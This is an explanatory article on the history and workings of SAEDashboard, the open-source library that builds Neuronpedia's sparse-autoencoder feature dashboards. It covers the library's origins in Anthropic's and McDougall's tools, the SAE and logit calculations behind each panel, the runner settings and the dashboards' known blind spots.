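# SAEDashboard: the library that generates Neuronpedia's feature dashboards

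## Feature dashboards and sae_vis, 2023 to spring 2024

SAEDashboard is an open-source Python library for examining the internal activity of a language model. It runs text through the model and through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites that activity as a sum of learned directions. For each direction, it records which text activates it and which next words it makes more likely. The library comes from Decode Research, the organisation behind the website Neuronpedia, where visitors in 2026 can search more than 50 million such directions. On the library's package page, *SAEDashboard* (2024), Decode Research describes it as an extension of an earlier tool, Callum McDougall's sae_vis. Both tools trace back to web pages that the AI company Anthropic put online in October 2023.

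### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. In an MLP layer, one of the two main kinds of layer in a transformer, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to study the model is to examine neurons one at a time to see what makes each fire.

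*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Seeing one fire reveals very little about what the model is doing.

One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons, or a direction in activation space, instead of its own neuron. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts, so overlapping directions seldom interfere. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and the Anthropic team worked in parallel from this hypothesis, and both used SAEs to recover the directions.

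An SAE takes the activation vector x at one token, a list of d numbers, and computes from it a list f of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than d:

f = act(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

From f it then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

A feature, sometimes called a latent, is one of the m directions the SAE learns, and its activation f_i is how strongly it fires on the token in question. The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows, and the SAE compares x with row i to detect feature i. The vector b_enc holds one number per feature, which shifts the threshold at which that feature fires. The function act removes negative values; Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which sets them to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has m columns, and column i is the direction of feature i. The vector b_dec is a fixed offset of d numbers, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back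 at the end.

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty drives most entries of f to zero, so a few features have to account for each token. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of features at once on every token. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries (sets of learned features) of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

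Training produces two matrices and two offsets. A person can't tell from these that feature 3,450 has to do with Arabic, and has to look at the feature's behaviour to find out. With thousands of features to examine, the person needs a standard page for viewing them.

### Anthropic's dashboard

With the paper, the Anthropic team published an interactive view of every feature in 90 dictionaries. Brian Chen built the interface with support from Shan Carter, replacing a much earlier version by Trenton Bricken. Each feature's entry showed example texts with the tokens where the feature fired highlighted in colour. It also showed the feature's effect on the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token before conversion to probabilities.

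The example texts came from several levels of activation, from the strongest downwards. A page with only the top examples would have made the Arabic feature look more specific to Arabic script than it is. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 98% where the activation was above 5, but only 25% where the feature was barely active.

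For the logits, the team multiplied the feature's direction through the weights between it and the output, which gives a list of the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. This list can mislead, because the effects may be too small to matter, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. So the team also ran real text through the model with the feature set to zero, and underlined the tokens that the model then predicted worse or better. The two methods agreed for the Arabic feature. The weight calculation has a limitation that also applies to everything built since: it captures only a feature's direct effect on the output. In the paper's one-layer model, features acted on the output almost directly, but in a deeper model later layers also use the feature.

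A second interface started instead from one of a fixed set of 25 texts and displayed all the features active on each token.

Other researchers had a practical reason to want these pages for their own SAEs. In most of machine learning, test loss shows whether training has worked, but Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory equivalent for SAEs. They relied instead on several kinds of evidence, starting with manual inspection of whether the features seemed interpretable. Anyone who trained an SAE after them had the same problem, and the published pages covered only Anthropic's own dictionaries. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, replicated the core results on another one-layer model and released two trained SAEs, along with a tutorial on how to interpret a feature. SAEs were now fairly easy to obtain, but a convenient way to inspect them was still hard to find.

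### McDougall's reproduction

McDougall filled this gap with sae_vis. The code was available well before its official announcement. McDougall had written *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), a set of exercises for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. In the discussion below the exercises, a reader asked how much a given feature matters to a model's predictions. McDougall directed the reader to an open-source SAE visualiser and gave two examples from it. Feature 8 fires on the syntax of Django, a web framework, and strongly predicts the token "django", usually correctly. Feature 7 often promotes wrong predictions. McDougall added that the tool gave no overall score for importance, so the reader would have to judge it from the examples.

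By the start of February 2024, Bloom had used dashboards from McDougall's reproduction to illustrate a new collection of SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). One dashboard showed a "President" feature that promotes the first names of presidents.

McDougall writes on the package page, *SAE Visualizer* (2024), that the package aims to replicate Anthropic's visualisations, and describes two views. In the feature-centric view, which is Anthropic's, the user picks a feature from a dropdown menu and sees, among other things, the sequences in a large dataset that activate it most strongly. In the prompt-centric view, the user types in a prompt, chooses one of its tokens and a metric, and sees the features that score highest on that metric for that token. This resembles Anthropic's second interface, except that the user can enter any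 text.

McDougall heavily restructured the code in March 2024. The README from that time, which Decode Research kept on an early package page for *SAEDashboard*, lists the changes. One page could now hold several features instead of one. The charts used D3, a JavaScript graphics library, so that hovering over a token could draw a line on a histogram. Users also gained full control over the layout, whereas before they could change only certain parameters.

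McDougall (2024) officially announced the library on 31 March 2024 in *SAE-VIS*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The post listed McDougall and Joseph Bloom as contacts for anyone who wanted to get involved, so Bloom was already close to the project before any fork existed.

The replies to *SAE-VIS* came largely from people using the library. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had "saved us the effort of writing our own". Another reply came from researchers training SAEs on attention layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a transformer, who had found the original version very useful. In their paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used dashboards to judge whether features were interpretable, sampling 30 random features from each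 layer's SAE and leaving out those that never fire. For GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, they judged an average of 80% of the sampled features interpretable, with a range from 60% in one layer to 97% in three others. They warn that the samples are small and that human judgement may be flawed. If anything, I would put the second warning more strongly, because the judgements were based on dashboards, and anything a dashboard failed to show could not count against a feature.

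The third early user was Johnny Lin, who wrote that Neuronpedia had been using sae_vis extensively to generate dashboards.

### Neuronpedia changes its purpose

Lin, a former Apple engineer, had launched Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game. Players saw the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 Small, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a better one. An automated procedure scored each new explanation at a cost of about $0.24. Lin told players on the forum LessWrong that the money came from personal savings, which was why the site at first accepted only three new explanations per player per day. Players also kept finding neurons with several unrelated meanings. The "skip" button did not record this, and Lin agreed that the game needed a way for players to report it.

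SAE features seemed better things to explain, and Bloom's release of 2 February 2024 supplied many of them. It contained 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for each layer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Neuronpedia's page for the first SAE, *0-RES-JB*, gives its size as 24,576 features, or 32 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions. Twelve SAEs of that size have almost 295,000 features in total.

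Bloom had dashboards for only about 54,000 of the features, less than a fifth of the total. Readers could download them in files covering all the features of two layers and the first 5,000 of a third. Training had become much faster. A week earlier Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features, and now one with 25,000 took three hours. The dashboard code had not sped up as much, and Bloom wrote that work on making it more efficient was still under way.

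Lin replied in the comments below the release. Without being asked, Lin had generated activation data for roughly the first 3,000 features in each of the 12 layers, uploaded them to Neuronpedia and added what Lin called the "Anthropic dashboard". Lin named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", and promised to regenerate everything once Bloom had improved the SAEs.

Less than two months later, Neuronpedia had changed from a game into a research service. On 25 March 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) presented it as a platform for SAE research, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. Lin worked on the site full-time and Bloom helped with its direction. By then it hosted more than 600,000 feature dashboards, from Bloom's set and from the attention SAEs of Kissane and Krzyzanowski. The announcement credits McDougall's reproduction for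 the dashboards. McDougall formally announced the library six days later.

Neuronpedia combined sae_vis with functions that a saved page could not offer. It stored activating examples in a database and ran servers where visitors could test a feature on new text. Lin and Bloom point out that such testing is useful because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. Each feature had its own web address, and programs could fetch its data in a machine-readable format. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short feature explanations, which Lin and Bloom admitted were "not currently amazing".

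Adding new SAEs was slow. In the discussion below the announcement, the team explained that it loaded each SAE into Bloom's code by hand, and that the amount of work depended on how much the SAE's design differed from those already supported. Researchers could expect to wait roughly one to two weeks after submitting an SAE, or possibly only days if it closely resembled an existing set. At the end of March, Lin replied to McDougall that a way to import sae_vis exports directly was "coming out soon".

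Even a single layer could strain the process. Lin uploaded one layer of another team's transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The upload contained about 22,000 dashboards, without histograms or automatic explanations, and the other layers had to wait.

McDougall had designed sae_vis to produce a page for someone to read. Its HTML file with a dropdown menu was enough for a researcher inspecting a few dozen features. Neuronpedia wanted every feature of every SAE that people sent in, so it needed code that could process a whole SAE in batches and write records for a database.

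## The fork of 2024 and how the library computes a dashboard

Decode Research built that code on a fork, or copy, of sae_vis. The early package pages for *SAEDashboard* describe it as a "detached fork" and a work in progress. On GitHub, which hosts both projects, a detached fork no longer links to the repository it came from.

### Dating the fork

Version numbers suggest that the fork took place between April and mid-July 2024. Decode Research still shipped McDougall's README with version 0.2.0 of *SAEDashboard*. The version history in that README stops at sae_vis 0.2.17, while McDougall's own list continues with 0.2.18, so the copy most likely dates from between those two releases. Neither entry has a date, but the one for 0.2.17 reads "use main branch of sae-lens", a reference to SAELens, Decode Research's library for training, loading and analysing SAEs. The first SAELens package appeared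 on 6 April, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a release list on a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi.

The later limit also comes from SAELens, whose developers released version 3.12.4 on 17 July. *Sae-lens*, a copy of the changelog published by the security company Safety, lists "Updated tutorials to use SAEDashboard" under that version. The developers hadn't finished switching over, as the README for the same release, *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), still directed readers to sae_vis for dashboards.

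SAEDashboard's Neuronpedia runner started out in SAELens. Around April, Lin contributed a "neuronpedia_runner" branch there to "generate and upload Neuronpedia artifacts", according to Safety's copy of the changelog. SAEDashboard now includes this runner and an ordinary one that produces pages for people to read.

McDougall kept developing sae_vis separately for a while, and version 0.3.0 was a major rewrite. McDougall has since stopped actively maintaining it, citing the demands of a job, and suggests that some users may prefer SAELens, which "uses a fork of this repo".

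### From single pages to forty million

Unlike the original, the fork was meant for "feature dashboard creation at scale", as Decode Research put it in a later README for *SAEDashboard*. The to-do list in version 0.3.0 already included a server for testing dashboard generation on several GPUs, measurements of how efficiently the code used them, and a way to split the features among parallel jobs "so we can get this all moving much faster".

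Decode Research uploaded version 0.3.0 with Python 3.12.5, which came out in August 2024, so the list became public that month at the earliest. By then the team faced a very large job, because Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. SAELens added support for it on 5 August.

Lin requested funding on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to generate 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, roughly 60 times as many as Neuronpedia had hosted in March. The plan also included auto-interp, in which a language model writes a short explanation of each feature. The team was Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges, and Lin reported that they had already generated about 20% of the dashboards, or roughly 8 million. All the money would go to computing, in an amount already agreed. The only risk Lin foresaw was a sudden jump in prices to something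 like ten times the expected level.

Neel Nanda, who had suggested the application, expected to fund at least part of it. Austin Chen of Manifund also supported it but found the write-up "a bit sparse" and asked the team to publish and link the finished data. Lin explained that it was brief out of caution about what Google DeepMind might want to keep private, then added details. Lin did not name the software generating the dashboards, but it was presumably SAEDashboard, since Decode Research had written it for this kind of job.

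The numbers have grown since. In a 2026 newsletter, Neuronpedia announced dashboards for more than 64 million features across ten Gemma 3 models, though it was still uploading some.

### From text to feature activations

The quick-start example in the current *SAEDashboard* README loads GPT-2 Small and one SAE from Bloom's February 2024 release. Bloom trained this SAE on the residual stream as it enters layer 6 of the model's 12 layers, numbered from 0.

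Before computing anything, the example calls a function named fold_W_dec_norm. Feature i adds f_i d_i to the rebuilt vector, where d_i is column i of the decoder matrix W_dec. These columns can have different lengths after training. A feature with a long column can make a large contribution from a small activation, so the activation values of two features are hard to compare. The function fixes this by dividing each column by its length n_i. To compensate, it multiplies row i of the encoder matrix W_enc and entry i of b_enc by n_i. Since ReLU(n_i a) = n_i ReLU(a) for any positive n_i, the activation grows by the same factor that the column shrinks by:

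(n_i f_i)(d_i / n_i) = f_i d_i

Suppose d_i is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the feature's activation is 0.2. The feature contributes (0.6, 0.8). After rescaling, the column is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 1, so the contribution is still (0.6, 0.8).

Newer SAE designs complicate the argument. A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each feature, which must also scale by n_i. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest activations at each token, so rescaling before that selection could change which features it keeps. SAELens added the folding function around the end of May 2024, according to the changelog copied by Safety. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how much SAE features depend on the random seed, still follows the convention of scaling decoder columns to unit length after training.

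The user supplies the text as a set of token sequences, and the SaeVisRunner class does the main computation. It passes the tokens through the model, collects the activation vector at the chosen point for each token, and applies the SAE's encoder. In the example, the user asked for features 0 to 255, about 1% of the SAE's 24,576. Each feature gets one activation value per token, usually zero, and most of the dashboard is computed from these values.

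Two settings in SaeVisConfig, the object that holds the user's choices, divide this work into manageable pieces:

- minibatch_size_tokens is the number of tokens in each forward pass through the model, according to the README. The example sets it to 256.
- minibatch_size_features is the number of features the runner handles at a time. The example sets it to 64, so the runner works through the 256 features in four groups.

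Lower values reduce peak memory use but make the run slower. Smaller feature groups slow it down the most, because the runner needs activations over the whole text for every group. At 64 features per group, this whole SAE would take 384 groups.

### From activations to panels

In the README, Decode Research lists activations, logits and correlations as the main contents of a dashboard and refers to Anthropic's page for the general design.

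To choose text examples, the library ranks sequences by how strongly the feature fires in them and keeps the top ones. Anthropic's design also includes some weaker firings. A histogram shows the distribution of nonzero activations. The firing density is the share of all tokens on which the activation is above zero, so a feature that fires on 2,000 tokens out of a million has a density of 0.2%. A high density often means that the feature responds to something very general or to nothing a person can name.

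The correlation tables list other features that tend to be active on the same tokens. The library computes each entry by comparing two features' activation values token by token. Early versions of sae_vis compared features only with those of a second SAE, called encoder B. McDougall added a table for pairs of features in the same SAE in version 0.2.9, well before the fork. This table can help a reader notice that two features cover nearly the same concept.

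The logit panel needs no text at all. The model turns its final residual stream into logits by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The library multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the same matrix:

direct effect on token t = d_i · (column t of W_U)

Take the rescaled direction from before, (0.6, 0.8), and an invented vocabulary of four tokens:

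| Token | Column of W_U | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| the | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| apple | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 |
| run | (−2, −1.5) | −0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −2.4 |

The dashboard would put "king" at the top of the promoted tokens and "run" at the top of the suppressed ones. With an activation of 1, the feature raises the logit of "king" relative to "the" by 1.8, which multiplies the odds of "king" relative to "the" by e^1.8, or about 6. In a real model, the numbers don't translate as directly into odds, because a final normalisation step rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the panel shows only the most promoted and most suppressed ones.

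Finally, the function save_feature_centric_vis writes the results to an HTML file, which a reader can open in a browser without the model, the SAE or a GPU. The Neuronpedia runner uses the same kind of data but writes it in batches for the website.

### What the panels can miss

The logit list covers only a feature's direct effect, so it is most informative for features near the end of a model. In the README's example, any of blocks 6 to 11 can strengthen that effect, cancel it or use the feature for something else. An early feature may strongly affect the prediction even if its list of promoted tokens is meaningless.

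Anthropic's second method, setting the feature to zero on real text, includes the other paths. Researchers call this ablation, and McDougall added a measure based on it in version 0.3.0 of sae_vis. When the user hovers over a token, the page shows how much the probability of the correct next token changes. McDougall added this measure after the fork, so Decode Research's original copy did not include it.

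The text examples have a different weakness, which is that a person can usually find some theme in a handful of passages, especially if they can keep adjusting the display. *A selection of randomly selected SAE features*, a partly joking forum post, sets out to avoid "reading tea-leaves" and then reports that features which first looked uninterpretable often made sense after further investigation or "tweaking of dashboards". Continuing to investigate and adjust may be good research practice, but it also gives the reader more chances to see a pattern that isn't there.

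Readers can't learn from the examples how often the feature fails to fire, because the library selects passages in which it fired. If a feature seems to represent harmful requests, the dashboard can show that it fires on them, and the weaker examples may reveal that it fires on other things too, but the dashboard can't show the harmful requests on which the feature didn't fire.

Neuronpedia addresses this by letting visitors test features live on new text. In 2026, visitors can also run their own text through a model and search for the features that respond most strongly. Both methods can find misses that no saved dashboard would contain, but they take a person's time, and there are tens of millions of features.

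Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) automated the test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, after using Neuronpedia's API for their first explorations. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 passages that activated it, consisting of the 10 strongest and 5 more sampled with a preference for higher activations. Each passage included the 10 tokens on either side of the one where the feature fired. They then had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, write 10 new texts similar to these passages, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

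The prompt contained no written explanation of the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic explanation had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general or imprecise. An auto-interp label can likewise sound right and still describe far more text than the feature responds to.

In their most detailed analysis, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in a Gemma Scope SAE. They dropped features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages or that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Most of these scored well. But of the 1,347 that an automated test rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

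That is 6% and just under 2%, so features in this group that looked clear were usually reliable too. It is hard to conclude more because the filtering removed almost four fifths of the sample, including all the rare features, and may have favoured simple ones.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their features with real activating passages and texts written for unrelated features. People then rated the texts without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real passages. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated to its feature, so the features were failing to activate on text that people thought should activate them.

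Tian and colleagues describe one known cause, feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, so a general "math" feature may not fire when a more specific "algebra" feature does. Someone who reads only the "math" dashboard would have no reason to suspect this.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity on average. In Gemma Scope, the averages were 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The filter removed more features from the larger SAEs, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable, but the decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often features fired. They found the same trend across seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which other researchers had developed to deal with the problems of larger dictionaries.

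## From a trained SAE to a Neuronpedia page: the route documented since 2025

Until 2025, researchers who wanted their SAEs on Neuronpedia had to ask the team to upload them. On the documentation page *Upload Your SAEs*, the team asked them to fill in a form that took less than five minutes, and promised to reply within 72 hours. The team called the process "somewhat manual right now" and expected to automate it soon.

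On 31 March 2025, Lin made Neuronpedia's code public, along with more than 4 terabytes of data. Lin wrote in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that collaborations had depended too heavily on the team's engineering time. Researchers could now run their own copy of the site, public or private, and load their own SAEs into it. Lin thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would struggle to use the code, and planned tutorials on loading SAEs and dashboards. Lin still called the setup process "in a word, crap" three weeks later in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025).

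The instructions for dashboards are in the README of the site's code repository, Neuronpedia (2023). They were still marked "under construction" in April 2026, but they cover the whole route. Decode Research's README for *SAEDashboard* 0.7.3 describes the Neuronpedia integration as "currently only used internally", although Neuronpedia's README gives outsiders the command to run.

### The example SAEs

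The worked example uses SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. David Chanin released them in April 2025 with the post *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*. He trained them on 750 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, using leftover computing time from MATS, a research training programme. The set contains 25 SAEs, one for the residual stream after each of layers 0 to 24. Each has 32,768 features, of which about 40 fire on an average token.

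A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation vector several times, using more of its features each time. Chanin's SAEs do this with the first 128 features, then the first 512, 2,048 and 8,192, and finally all 32,768. If x̂_k is the result from the first k features, training minimizes the combined error:

‖x − x̂_128‖² + ‖x − x̂_512‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_32768‖²

The first 128 features have to be useful without any of the others, so they tend to represent things that occur often, such as parts of speech. Chanin expected this to reduce feature absorption.

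### Making the SAE findable

The first step is to upload the weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The SAELens function upload_saes_to_huggingface does this and puts each SAE in its own folder. The developers recommend naming the folder after the hook point, the place in the model where the SAE reads activations, such as blocks.12.hook_resid_post for layer 12.

Neuronpedia lists the architecture of the layer 12 SAE as "jumprelu", although Chanin trained it with BatchTopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens, so whether a feature stays active on one token can depend on the other tokens in the batch. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, SAELens saves such SAEs in JumpReLU form so that they work on batches of any size.

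Next, the researcher downloads the SAELens code and adds an entry to pretrained_saes.yaml, its list of known SAEs. For layer 12, the example entry would contain the following:

| Field | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of the entry | gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc | The whole set of SAEs |
| model | gemma-2-2b | The language model, by its name in TransformerLens, the library that runs it |
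| repo_id | Chanin's user name, chanind, followed by the repository's name | The Hugging Face repository with the weights |
| id | blocks.12.hook_resid_post | One SAE in the set |
| path | standard/blocks.12.hook_resid_post | That SAE's folder in the repository |
| l0 | 40 | The average number of active features per token |
| neuronpedia | gemma-2-2b/12-matryoshka-res-dc | The web address planned for its pages |

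Another field, conversion_func, stays empty if SAELens can already read the SAE's configuration. The entry connects a set of weights to a model and a web address, and a mistake in one line can break that connection. The example differs from the published result, whose address ends in 12-res-matryoshka-dc, so the README may not be an exact record of the run behind those pages.

SAEDashboard normally installs the published version of SAELens, which doesn't contain the new entry. The researcher therefore downloads SAEDashboard too and replaces its copy of SAELens with the edited one. The replacement takes two commands in Poetry, a tool for managing Python dependencies.

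### What the runner does with three million tokens

SAEDashboard's main job in this route is to run the command neuronpedia-runner. The researcher gives it the set and SAE names from the new entry, a text dataset and an output folder. Four settings then determine the size of the job:

- n-prompts is the number of text passages, 24,576 in the example.
- n-tokens-in-prompt is the length of each passage, 128 tokens.
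- n-prompts-in-forward-pass is the number of passages the model processes at once, 128.
- n-features-per-batch is the number of features the runner handles at a time, also 128.

The developers advise leaving the last three at 128. The example therefore covers 24,576 × 128 = 3,145,728 tokens, which the model can process in 192 forward passes.

Memory is the reason for handling features in batches. In float32, the number format that the example uses for the SAE, each activation value takes up 4 bytes. A table of every feature's activation on every token would need

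3,145,728 tokens × 32,768 features × 4 bytes ≈ 412 GB

while a batch of 128 features needs

3,145,728 tokens × 128 features × 4 bytes ≈ 1.6 GB

Only about 40 of the 32,768 features fire on a typical token, so almost all of the full table would be zeros. With batches, the runner never holds the whole table, but it has to process 256 batches to cover the SAE.

Before starting, the researcher deletes any old files in the cached_activations folder. The name suggests the runner saves the model's activations there and reuses them for each batch of features. Without a cache, 256 batches would take 49,152 forward passes instead of 192.

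Neuronpedia's developers estimate that a run for one SAE takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, depending on the hardware and model size. At that rate, all 25 layers would take at least twelve and a half hours on one machine, and perhaps several days. As of Lin's newsletter of 21 April 2025, the team had finished one layer for Gemma 2 2B and one for Gemma 2 9B, and hoped to have the rest ready the following week.

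The amount of text limits which features get a useful page. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 31 times in this run, enough for a reader to look for a pattern. One that fires once in a million tokens would fire about three times, and one that fires once in ten million probably wouldn't fire at all. A feature's firings also often cluster in a few passages, so 31 firings may come from far fewer than 31 different texts.

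The amount of text Neuronpedia uses to generate dashboards varies by release. It used 36,864 prompts (about 4.7 million tokens) for a Gemma Scope SAE and 32,768 prompts (about 4.2 million tokens) for an SAE on the small model Pythia-70M. An empty page therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in every release.

Chanin's SAE has a context size of 1,024 tokens, eight times the length of a dashboard passage. A feature that responds to something several hundred tokens earlier could therefore be active in ordinary use but have no good examples on its page.

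The developers usually recommend text from the model's own training dataset. Their example uses the Pile, which also supplied the SAEs' training text. A poor choice can spoil the dashboards, as Neuronpedia's team found with an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that ordinary Python datasets contained comments, names and strings with words unfamiliar to the model, and that the strongest activations on this text were uninterpretable. The team got better results after replacing or removing those words and regenerating the dashboards from the simplified code.

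### Conversion, upload and import

The researcher must still convert the runner's output for Neuronpedia by switching to the Neuronpedia repository and running convert-saedashboard-to-neuronpedia.py, which guides them through the process.

The researcher then has to email Lin to arrange for the converted files to go into Neuronpedia's bucket on S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. This is awkward for someone who only wants a private copy of the site, because the documented import takes its data from this shared bucket. Lin had advertised private copies as a benefit of the open-source release, but a researcher with confidential SAEs would have to find another way to load them.

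Once the files are in the bucket, the researcher opens the admin page of the local copy, finds the SAE and clicks "Download". The developers warn that importing even one layer of Bloom's GPT-2 Small set can take 30 minutes to an hour. If the connection fails, the import can't resume. The admin page doesn't check for missing data, so the researcher has to check and restart the import if any is missing.

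The instructions end with this local copy and include no step for outsiders to publish the pages on neuronpedia.org. So the team still decides whether to publish them, as it did when researchers filled in the form.

### After the import

The imported pages contain results that SAEDashboard calculated in advance. Testing a feature on new text requires the language model, which runs on a separate inference server. That server also finds the features that fire on a given text and handles steering, in which a user adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output.

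A new local copy has no inference server, so these functions don't work at first. The user has to start one for the model, and the local setup supports only one server at a time. The server relies on the SAELens list to find the SAE, and Neuronpedia's developers have not yet documented how to load an SAE that isn't on that list.

Lin used the live functions to test one of Chanin's layer 12 features. A search with a set of words beginning with "z" found a feature that seemed to respond to that letter. Lin then sent 427 English Scrabble words beginning with "z" through the site's API, and the feature fired on all of them. A list of top examples could not have shown this. The test did not measure false alarms, because every word in it began with "z".

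Auto-interp runs on another server, using Delphi, a library from the research organisation EleutherAI that can also score explanations. For large numbers of features, Neuronpedia's developers direct users to Delphi or a separate batch script. When EleutherAI released an earlier version of Delphi, it estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, 32,768 features would cost about $28 or $186, though both models are now old and the price would vary with the length of the examples.

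Labels for these SAEs can be hard to reconcile with the rest of the page. Feature 122 in layer 12 fires on 11% of tokens, and the tokens it promotes most are single capital letters such as S, P and R. GPT-4o-mini labelled it "specific coding or technical terminology related to data structures and types". The label might describe some of the activating texts, but it seems too narrow for a feature that fires this often. The page had no score for the label.

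Searching these labels requires another service, an OpenAI model that turns the search term into a list of 256 numbers. Neuronpedia uses this list to find labels with similar meanings, so a search for "cat" also finds "feline". Without an OpenAI key, a local copy returns no search results.

The software behind the live functions has since changed. On 31 August 2026, Lin presented a new engine for all of Neuronpedia's production work, including activations and steering, in *Introducing: interp-engine*. Lin did not mention SAEDashboard, so it is unclear whether the new engine helps generate dashboards.

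### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The runner can also produce dashboards for transcoders, with separate options for ordinary transcoders, skip transcoders, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Skip transcoders add a direct linear path from input to output. CLT features read from one layer and can write to several later ones.

Researchers use transcoders and CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's output. A reader needs a dashboard to find out what an unfamiliar feature in a graph responds to. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) announced a joint post on this research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists a set of transcoders by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski from the same month.

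For CLTs, SAEDashboard can't yet load weights from Hugging Face, so the user has to supply a local folder with up to three files:

- A weights file, in .safetensors or .pt format.
- A configuration file, cfg.json, with the number of features and layers, the size of the model's activation vectors, the activation function, the normalization method and the hook point for the inputs.
- A statistics file, norm_stats.json, if the CLT uses "mean_std" normalization.

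The third file contains a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of the input vector at every layer. If the CLT learned from normalized inputs, the runner has to convert each new input x in the same way before applying the encoder:

normalized x = (x − mean) / standard deviation

If the statistics were wrong, the encoder's inputs would be on a different scale than in training, and the dashboard could show features firing on the wrong tokens.

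The hook point is another likely source of mistakes. A CLT's original configuration often names it as NNsight or Hugging Face's Transformers library does, but SAEDashboard requires the TransformerLens name, which the user has to find by hand.

Each run covers the features of one layer, which the user selects with clt_layer_idx. The example for GPT-2 Small uses 5, the sixth layer. The model has 12 layers, so dashboards for the whole CLT would take 12 runs. A feature in layer 5 can have a separate decoder direction for each of layers 5 to 11, which complicates the logit panel. For an ordinary SAE feature, the library multiplies one decoder direction by the unembedding matrix. This feature could have seven directions, and Decode Research doesn't explain in the README how the library chooses or combines them.

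## Maintenance and users, 2025 to 2026

Decode Research asks people to open a GitHub issue if they have a question about SAEDashboard, such as how it combines a CLT feature's decoder directions. Outsiders can't easily tell who would answer.

### Releases and maintainers

In April 2026, the latest release on the package page for *SAEDashboard* was version 0.7.3. Decode Research uploaded it with Python 3.13.7, which came out in August 2025, so the release can't be older than that. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

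The release came from Joseph Bloom's personal GitHub account, jbloomAus. In November 2025, Decode Research's GitHub page listed only SAELens. The account name is weak evidence that Bloom still works on the library. He co-founded Decode Research but has moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the May 2026 newsletter by Lin and Chanin (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bloom appears only as having requested a feature for another tool.

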